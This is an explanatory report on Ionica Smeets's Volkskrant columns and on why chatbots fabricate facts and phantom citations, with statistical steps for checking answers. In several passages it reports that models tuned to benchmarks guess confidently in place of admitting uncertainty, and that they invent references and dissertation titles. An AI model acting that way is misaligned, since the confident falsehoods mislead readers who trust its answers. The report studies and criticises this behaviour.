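# Ionica Smeets's de Volkskrant columns on ChatGPT and generative AI

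## Who Ionica Smeets is and how chatbots come to state falsehoods

Ionica Smeets (Delft, 1979) is a Dutch mathematician, professor of science communication at Leiden University and weekly columnist for the newspaper de Volkskrant. She had been writing for the paper about numbers and research for some twelve years when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a large language model that a company offers as a conversation partner. Such a model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers. Some of those answers contain fabrications, which are false statements that the chatbot presents as fact. The usual term in the research literature is "hallucinations".

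Smeets began studying computer science in Delft on the recommendation of a school careers adviser, she told Beuving in *Het keerpunt van Ionica Smeets* (2015). She passed the first year but envied the mathematics students, and she switched to mathematics a week after the ceremony for her first-year certificate. She then went to Leiden for a doctorate on continued fractions, a topic in number theory. At the interview for that post, the mathematician Hendrik Lenstra asked whether she wanted to become a journalist or a mathematician. She said journalist and thought she had given the wrong answer, but later learned that it had counted in her favour.

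In Leiden, Smeets met Jeanine Daems, and in March 2006 the two doctoral students started a blog, Wiskundemeisjes ("maths girls"), because Smeets knew a very good physics blog but none about mathematics. *Math Girls Rule* (Cornelissen, 2008) lists strange deaths of mathematicians, puzzles and knitting instructions for Klein bottles among the blog's contents. The blog won prizes, and in 2010 it got a regular feature in de Volkskrant, according to the literature festival ILFU's *Ionica Smeets*. Smeets worked as an independent science journalist from 2011 until Leiden University (2015) announced her part-time chair, which began on 1 July of that year. She said at the time that she would keep writing columns to stay in touch with practice. According to Leiden University's *Ionica Smeets*, her research subjects include how exaggeration in press releases affects health news and how experts and lay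 people understand the same jargon differently.

### Five hundred words a week

Smeets described the column in *Lessen voor The Tower of Science* (2024), a Van der Leeuw lecture that replied to the novelist David Mitchell. The lecture is about facts and stories and does not mention AI. She said that she had written a column every week for fifteen years, and that the hours she spent on it were often her favourite of the week. A column's five hundred words are just enough for a catchy opening, a middle that sets out one idea properly, and a punchline. She also likes to break this pattern, for example with seven homework problems, a furious letter, or a secret message in the first letters of the sentences.

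A column from April 2011 on the three-door problem best illustrates what fits into that length and what has to be left out. A quiz contestant picks one of three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and asks whether the contestant wants to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. Smeets recalled in her inaugural lecture, *Enige beschouwingen over de waarde der wetenschapscommunicatie* (2016), that she had room for two explanations. One was to imagine a hundred doors. The other was that a contestant who switches wins whenever the first choice was a goat, which happens two times in three. A few mathematicians wrote in to say that one should really add the conditions that the procedure is fixed in advance and that a host with two goats to choose from picks at random. Many other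 readers wrote in anger, and Smeets needed a second column to explain it all again.

So a column has room for one idea, with an argument or a striking figure from a study, but usually not for a proof. In a column on a conjecture by the mathematician Han Baudet, Smeets tells readers that the proof will not fit and works through a small example with the numbers 1 to 9 instead. The columns also have little room for a study's methods, so a reader who wants to check a figure has to go to the study itself. The columns are in de Volkskrant's archive, and Smeets's website republishes a selection in full, each with a note that it appeared earlier in the newspaper. Sometimes the website version includes extra material. Under a column about coots and moorhens, which reported that 0.8 percent of more than 600 schoolchildren could name the moorhen, she later added a link to the published study.

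The newspaper's opinion editors printed one of the angry letters about the three doors. Its writer explained, in confident and well-formed sentences, that each of the two remaining doors had a 2/3 chance of hiding the car. Those chances add up to 4/3, which is impossible, but readers could only notice the mistake by doing the sum, not from the wording.

### How a false ending comes to read like a true one

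Fabrications in a chatbot's answer are hard to spot for much the same reason, though they arise differently. A large language model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every next fragment of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The invented percentages below illustrate this for a text that begins "Smeets and Daems started their".

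| Text so far | Some possible next words |
|---|---|
| Smeets and Daems started their | blog 80%, website 12%, column 5% |
| … started their blog | in 70%, together 10%, because 4% |
| … their blog in | March 30%, 2006 20%, Leiden 15% |
| … blog in March | 2006 40%, 2007 25%, 2005 20%, 2008 10% |

The chance that the program writes the true sentence, ending in 2006, is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6.7 percent. For the same sentence ending in 2007, it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 4.2 percent. The two sentences differ only in the last word, and both are good English. Of every hundred runs that get as far as "March", 55 continue with one of the three false years. A word like "bicycle" would have a probability close to zero there, because people do not write such sentences. The program is therefore much better at avoiding words that do not fit than at choosing the true year over a false one.

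Whatever the program draws becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest. After "2007" it may well write that the newspaper feature followed three years later, which is consistent with 2007 and makes the mistake look better supported. In *HalluHard*, a test built from longer conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that fabrications increase in later turns as early errors carry over.

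According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the true year would be only slightly ahead because the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling follows rules that recur in millions of sentences, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but dates follow no such rules. OpenAI compares predicting a date to sorting photographs of pets by the animal's birthday. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but however good it gets, it can't work out a birthday from a photograph.

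The research paper behind that explanation makes the point exact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and false. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model fresh from its first training on text, they prove that

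error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

where the sorting error comes from a test that is half valid and half false statements. For a birthday there are 364 false dates against two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. A model that sorts 10 percent of birthday statements wrongly will therefore produce a false birthday at least 19 percent of the time or so.

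For facts that follow no pattern, the share of false answers will be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text occur only once, for example in an obituary, one should expect false answers on at least 20 percent of birthdays. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it occurs so often.

Some researchers disagree about how much of this comes from writing word by word. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, expects fabrications to persist as long as the technique is based on predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues object that people also produce one word at a time. Their proof supports this objection because it doesn't use the order of the words and applies to any program that closely imitates the distribution of its training text.

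References are more prone to this than most kinds of text. Almost every part of a reference follows a pattern: a surname, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a university that does that sort of work. Only the combination is arbitrary, and for most publications it is rarely mentioned. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama placed the dissertation at MIT in 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001, and it looks no more genuine than the other three. A reference to a publication that does not exist is called a phantom citation.

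Readers may add to the problem. Shao reviews research suggesting that people judge a chatbot by its fluency and confident tone, often without considering accuracy, but notes that researchers still need to test how persuasive fabrications in particular are.

### Why a guess can pay better than "I don't know"

A chatbot doesn't have to give a date, though. After the first training, companies train a model further to make it useful in conversation, and to some extent they teach it to decline to answer. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew, its three attempts gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

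Their explanation is that developers tune models to do well on tests, and that most tests work like a bad exam. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Someone who guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, and someone who leaves it blank has none. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave some.

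OpenAI's own figures show that ranking models by correct answers can hide how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly, got 75 percent wrong and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and declined 52 percent. The older model ranks higher by correct answers, but it is more useful for a reader to know how often an answer is right when the chatbot gives one, which is about 24 percent for the older model and 46 percent for the newer.

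Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only above 90 percent confidence. At 60 percent the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, while "I don't know" scores zero. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and their account suits a company that sells chatbots, because it puts much of the blame on tests the whole industry uses. The arithmetic still holds, but how much of the problem it explains is less certain, because test scores are not the only thing that shapes a model. Companies also train models on the judgments of people who compare answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that these people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

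Researchers also dispute whether fabrication can ever disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no large language model can be free of it on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues argue that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. Both claims can be true, it seems, if declining to answer counts as avoiding fabrication. Such a program would be of little use to most people, however. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which better training could draw on.

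### What web search and longer reasoning have changed

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The program fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. If that input included Cornelissen's article about the blog, the model in the table above would put nearly all its probability on 2006. Web search nearly solves the problem for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 percent for a GPT-5 model with web search on SimpleQA, a test in which about 3 percent of the official answers are thought to be wrong.

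Their own test is much harder. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-up questions from a second model. Outside programming, an automatic judge checks whether each cited source exists and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, fabricated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. The researchers picked niche subjects on purpose, so these are not rates for everyday questions. Their judge agreed with human checkers on the content of sources in 88 percent of cases, which leaves some room for error. Even with search, models still attribute invented content to real sources. For instance, one model correctly named the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions must have answers that do not change over time.

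Search also brings in whatever is on the web, including false stories. Shao gives the example of Google's AI summaries, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

Longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, helps when the answer can be worked out in steps. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, and at most reasoning can lead it to answer "I don't know". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported in 2024 that its early reasoning models declined to answer more often. Yet o4-mini, which also reasons, declined only 1 percent of the time, so how often a model declines seems to depend on how the company trains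 it. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning reduces fabrication, but that more reasoning does not always reduce it further.

Progress up to late 2026 is uneven. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that an unreleased Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent on a test of factual knowledge, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. Without that condition, a model that declined every question would rank first. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found hardly any change in how often models invent names of software packages, an error closely related to the phantom citation. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names that five models mentioned did not exist, compared with 3.6 percent for the best model of 2024. The five did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

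Chatbots can do well on subjects that many people have written about. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a test in which chatbots debunked most of a set of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, but others presented outdated figures as current or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four. In a handful of cases, the answer to the same question changed from one day to another, which is less surprising given that chatbots draw their words by chance.

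## What Smeets has written about ChatGPT and other chatbots

A limited search found no column or interview in which Smeets discusses ChatGPT or any other chatbot, so there is no basis so far for attributing any opinion or advice about them to her. She may still have written about them, because the search reached only some older pages of her website, not the newspaper's archive, and a weekly column would have run to about two hundred instalments in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Another place to look is her lecture *Why we aren't always convinced by facts*, which she gave for Leiden University's anniversary on 8 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

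Smeets's website carries some remarks about AI by Claes de Vreese, professor of AI and society at the University of Amsterdam. He spoke at a gala on science and society that Smeets and Jim Jansen, editor-in-chief of the Dutch edition of *New Scientist*, hosted in Leiden in March 2022. According to Schoorl, whose report of the evening is on the site, de Vreese warned that deepfake videos make it harder to tell what is real. Smeets's own monologue was about science communication. She urged the audience to listen to people they disagree with, and to aim at those who need information and not just those who are easiest to reach.

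An older column, from 5 November 2021, is still useful to someone checking a chatbot's answer, although it isn't about AI. It is a monologue by a drinker in a bar who plans to drive home. The drinker argues that at most 23 percent of road deaths are due to alcohol, so 77 percent happen without it, and driving after a cola must be much more dangerous. The sober companion objects that fewer than 23 percent of drivers are drunk, and cites a calculation by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, that a driver with 1.5 per mille of alcohol in the blood has twenty times the risk of an accident. The drinker laughs at the institute's name and asks who pays for it.

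The companion's first objection is enough to answer the drinker. Suppose drunk drivers make 2 percent of car journeys (an invented figure) and account for 23 percent of deaths. The other 98 percent of journeys then account for 77 percent of deaths. Each percent of journeys made drunk accounts for 11.5 percent of deaths (23 ÷ 2), and each percent made sober for about 0.8 percent (77 ÷ 98), so a drunk journey is nearly fifteen times as dangerous. The drinker would be right only if drunk drivers made more than 23 percent of all journeys.

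This error differs from a fabrication. A reader could look up the 23 percent, find that it is correct, and still draw a false conclusion, because the share of drivers who are drunk is missing. The same could happen to someone who checks only the figures and references in a chatbot's answer. Smeets wrote the column a year before ChatGPT came out, so the comparison with chatbots is not hers.

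## How to check a chatbot's answer

The four steps below draw on Smeets's columns, teaching and research. None of that material is about AI, so the advice on chatbots is this report's, not hers.

### Step 1: Check that the source exists

Phantom citations now appear even in scientific articles, where authors, reviewers and editors could have caught them. Early in 2026, dozens of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were found to cite publications that did not exist. According to De Groene Amsterdammer's *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026), this led the Dutch weekly and Utrecht University's Data School to investigate how common the problem was among researchers at Dutch universities. They examined more than 136,000 articles. One article in 1,400 contained a phantom citation in 2023, and one in 200 did in 2026, according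 to Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly*.

The figures count articles with at least one phantom citation, so they don't show how often a chatbot invents a reference when asked for one. They also don't prove by themselves that chatbots caused the rise. But several of the researchers involved told the magazine that they had asked a chatbot an innocent question, such as whether they had missed an important source. An article from Delft in *Climate Risk Management* contained fifteen references that did not exist. Its first author had used AI to find extra literature supporting certain claims and had not checked the results. This seems a particularly risky way to use a chatbot, because the user has already told it what the source should say.

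A reader can check a reference by searching for the exact title, opening the publication and comparing its authors, year and journal with those the chatbot gave. Many articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publication. If the code leads to a different article, at least part of the reference is wrong. Finding the title in someone else's reference list is not enough, because that author may have got it from a chatbot too. A real researcher's name in the reference proves little either. Delta also describes how Hanno van Keulen, a lecturer in Delft, discovered in early 2025 that dozens of articles listed him as a co-author without his knowledge.

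A failed search doesn't quite prove that a source is made up, since the title may contain a typo or the book may be old and obscure. But until someone finds the source, the claim that relies on it has no support.

### Step 2: Check that the source supports the claim as strongly as stated

A figure can be correct and still not support the conclusion, as with the drinker's 23 percent. *Hoe getallen je helpen om de wereld beter te begrijpen* (Smeets, 2019), a collection of her Volkskrant columns, gives another example. In 1990 the American lecturer Mike Adams published figures on deaths in his students' families. In weeks when no exam was approaching, an average of 0.05 relatives died per 100 students. In the week before an exam, the average was slightly more than 1, and 24 times as many grandmothers died as grandfathers. Students with poor grades lost the most relatives. Adams concluded that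 relatives worry themselves to death over grades. The psychologist Lee Jussim then made the resit extremely hard and told students so in advance, after which far fewer relatives died before the regular exam.

The joke is that some students invent a dead grandmother to get out of an exam. If a chatbot wrote "exams cause deaths among grandmothers (Adams, 1990)", the citation would pass the first step, because the publication exists. The sentence would still be a causal exaggeration, which means reporting that one thing causes another when the study showed only that they occur together.

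Less amusing cases are common in health news. In her inaugural lecture, Smeets discussed a Cardiff group's research on hundreds of press releases that twenty leading British universities sent out in 2011. A third of them turned an association into a cause. Exaggerated advice and animal results presented as if they applied to people were even more common. When a press release made the causal mistake, 81 percent of the news articles repeated it, compared with 18 percent that made the mistake when the press release had not. Much of the exaggeration was therefore there before a journalist started writing. A chatbot with web search may well find the press release or the news article first, so the reader should compare the answer's wording with the study itself. "Is associated with" is a weaker claim than "causes", and a result in rats may not hold for people.

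Smeets also co-wrote *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether quoting outside experts is associated with more careful reporting. The study used 462 press releases and 668 news articles from Britain in 2011, and 129 press releases and 185 news articles from the Netherlands in 2015. The researchers hand-coded these and the journal articles behind them, using a well-tested codebook for claims about correlations. Most news articles quoted someone, usually a study author. Only 7.5 percent of the British articles and 7.0 percent of the Dutch ones, about 63 articles in total, had a new quote from an outside expert. The odds of causal exaggeration were 2.6 times as high in articles without such a quote.

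An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of exaggeration are 2.6 times as high, not that 2.6 times as many articles exaggerate. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of the articles with an outside quote exaggerate. Their odds are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.6 gives odds of 0.65 for the articles without a quote, so about 39 percent of those exaggerate, roughly twice the share.

Claiming that the quote prevents the exaggeration would also be an exaggeration, because the link may not be causal. Perhaps reporters who have time to phone an outside expert also have time to read the study. The invented figures below show what could happen among 1,000 articles if careful reporters exaggerate in 10 percent of their articles and hurried reporters in 50 percent, whether or not they include a quote.

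| | Careful reporters | Hurried reporters | All reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an outside quote | 60 articles, 6 exaggerated | 10 articles, 5 exaggerated | 70 articles, 11 exaggerated |
| Without an outside quote | 440 articles, 44 exaggerated | 490 articles, 245 exaggerated | 930 articles, 289 exaggerated |

For all reporters together, the odds are 11 to 59 with a quote and 289 to 641 without one. The second figure is 2.4 times the first, almost the ratio that Bossema and colleagues found, even though the quote has no effect in this example. In reality, an outside expert may well prevent some mistakes, but an association alone can't show how much of the difference comes from that.

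An experiment could test the effect of a quote by assigning quotes to articles at random. Smeets described a similar experiment that was under way in 2016. Researchers changed the wording of press releases at random before universities sent them out, then followed the news coverage.

Sometimes circumstances provide something close to an experiment. Smeets gives the example of medical studies covered by the New York Times, which other researchers cited about seventeen times in the first year, compared with roughly ten times for studies the newspaper had not covered. A three-month strike in 1978 helped show whether the difference came from the publicity or from the newspaper picking more important studies. The editors kept choosing studies and writing articles for an edition that no reader received. Those studies got no more citations than the others, so the publicity seems to have caused the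 extra citations. To check a causal claim in a chatbot's answer, the reader can look in the source for random assignment or a comparison of this kind. If there is neither, the source usually supports only the claim that the two things occur together.

### Step 3: Ignore the tone of certainty

The three-door problem showed long before chatbots that large numbers of confident people can be wrong. The American columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the right answer in 1990 and received thousands of angry letters. According to Smeets, 65 percent of the academics who wrote to her disagreed with her solution, as did 92 percent of the other letter writers. People who agree with a column seldom write to say so, so these percentages don't represent all readers. One professional mathematician wrote that opening a door changes the chance for each of the two remaining doors to 1/2, and asked vos Savant to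 admit her mistake.

A reader can check who was right by counting the outcomes of 300 hypothetical games. The contestant picks door 1 every time, and the car is behind each door in 100 of the games. The host always reveals a goat, picking at random when both other doors hide one.

| Where the car is | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 50 games | 50 games |
| Door 2 | 0 games | 100 games |
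| Door 3 | 100 games | 0 games |

The host opens door 3 in 150 games. In 100 of those, the car is behind door 2, so switching wins two-thirds of the time. The same holds when the host opens door 2. The mathematician overlooked that the host's choice gives information about where the car is. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 only half the time.

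The answer 1/2 is correct for a slightly different game, in which the host doesn't know where the car is and opens one of the other two doors at random. When the car is behind door 2, this host opens door 3 in 50 games and accidentally reveals the car in the other 50. In total, the host opens door 3 and reveals a goat in 100 games. The car is behind door 1 in 50 of them and behind door 2 in the other 50, so switching makes no difference. A reader could not have noticed from the letter's tone that it answered the wrong question. A chatbot's answer can go wrong in the same way, so it is worth checking a calculation's assumptions before its arithmetic.

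Smeets's second column on the problem suggested playing the game many times. In a hundred games, switching wins about 67 times and staying about 33. One man wrote to her that he had played it with his wife for evenings on end, using cups and coins. He still didn't understand the answer, but he now believed it. Someone who doubts a chatbot's calculation can similarly try it with small numbers or simulate it. This doesn't work for dates or references, which the reader has to check against the source.

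Cautious wording can also be hard to interpret. In a clip for the educational broadcaster Schooltv, Smeets explains that "waarschijnlijk" ("probably") means 70 percent certain to some people and 90 percent to others. Suppose a chatbot puts "probably" in front of ten unrelated statements. If the word means 90 percent, a reader should expect one statement to be false, and the chance that all ten are true is about 35 percent. If it means 70 percent, the reader should expect three to be false, and the chance that all ten are true is below 3 percent. The reader can't tell from the word alone which percentage applies. A chatbot may give a percentage when asked, but even an exact number may not be well founded.

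The way a correct percentage is worded can affect a reader's decision. In her Van der Leeuw lecture, Smeets compares a 20 percent chance of being alive in five years with an 80 percent chance of dying within five years. Both mean the same, but people make different decisions depending on which one their doctor uses. A guideline for Dutch family doctors prescribes neutral communication, and Smeets wonders what that could be, because giving both sentences is more likely to confuse patients than to help them. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has more time than a patient in a consulting room, and can easily turn the percentage round to see whether the decision still seems right.

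### Step 4: Estimate the errors that remain

Someone who checks a text can't tell how many errors they missed, but two checkers can estimate that number by comparing their lists. In an undated message on a University of Amsterdam mailing list, someone who signs as Laura recommends a piece by Smeets in that weekend's Volkskrant. It explains a formula for estimating how many errors remain undiscovered after two people have checked a text. Laura suggests that students could use it after reviewing each other's work. The piece is probably the column "Fouten die je allebei vindt en fouten die je mist" ("Errors you both find and errors you miss") in Smeets's book, which would mean that it appeared in 2019 or earlier. The message does not give the formula, so the version used in the column is unconfirmed, as is the column's date.

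The standard two-reader estimate comes from the mathematician George Pólya. Albers (2017), in *Slim tellen*, gives it as

errors left ≈ (a − c)(b − c) ÷ c

where a and b are the numbers of errors that each reader found, and c is the number that both found. Suppose that one reader finds 20 errors in a chatbot's answer and another finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The formula gives 8 × 3 ÷ 12, or 2 errors left. If they have only 5 errors in common, it gives 15 × 10 ÷ 5, or 30.

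The second reader's success rate shows why. In the first case, this reader found 12 of the 20 errors on the first reader's list, or 60 percent. If the 15 errors this reader found are also 60 percent of all errors, there are 25 in total. Together the two readers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, which leaves 2 still to find. In the second case, the second reader found only 5 of the 20, or 25 percent. The total is then 60, of which they found 30.

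Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out Pólya's argument in general form. Let e be the unknown total, and let the readers find each error with probabilities p and q. Then a is about pe and b about qe. If the readers work independently, c is about pqe, and therefore

ab ÷ c ≈ (pe × qe) ÷ pqe = e

Subtracting the a + b − c errors already found gives ab ÷ c − a − b + c, which equals (a − c)(b − c) ÷ c.

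The estimate is rough for a short text. Albers mentions adding a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to push an estimate off. The usual formula is the square root of ab(a − c)(b − c) ÷ c³. That gives about 2 for the first example and 19 for the second, so "30 errors left" could easily be 15 or 45. If the readers find no errors in common, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Klazar proves that the estimate's relative error shrinks as the number of errors in the text grows, but the guarantee is weak for ordinary texts. If two readers each find half the errors, the text must contain roughly 138,000 errors before the theorem guarantees an estimate within 10 percent in 95 percent of cases. The estimate is usually much more accurate than this worst-case bound.

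A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the checkers find errors independently, and more data won't solve this. Suppose an answer has 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each checker finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each finds 45 + 5 = 50 errors. Both find an easy error with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they have 40.5 + 0.5 = 41 errors in common. Each also finds 9 that the other misses, so the formula gives 9 × 9 ÷ 41, or about 2 errors left. But they found only 59 different errors and missed 41. Because both checkers find mostly the same easy errors, their large overlap makes them look much more thorough than they are.

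Two copies of one model may well have this problem, since they learned from the same text and may accept the same false statements. If they produce identical lists, a, b and c are equal, and the formula gives zero however many errors remain. Albers describes a similar effect among people who follow the same news media. In an international poll, Dutch respondents guessed on average that 37 percent of their compatriots found abortion morally objectionable, but 8 percent of the respondents said they did themselves. Averaging more guesses doesn't help when most people err in the same direction.

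A better pair would be a chatbot and a person who opens the sources, or two people with different backgrounds. Both should check the whole answer for the same kinds of error, without seeing each other's lists until they have finished. If one checks only references and the other only calculations, they will find almost none of the same errors and the estimate will be far too high. They should remove false alarms before counting, because a correct statement that one checker marks as an error raises a or b but not c. If the checkers are likely to miss the same errors, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.
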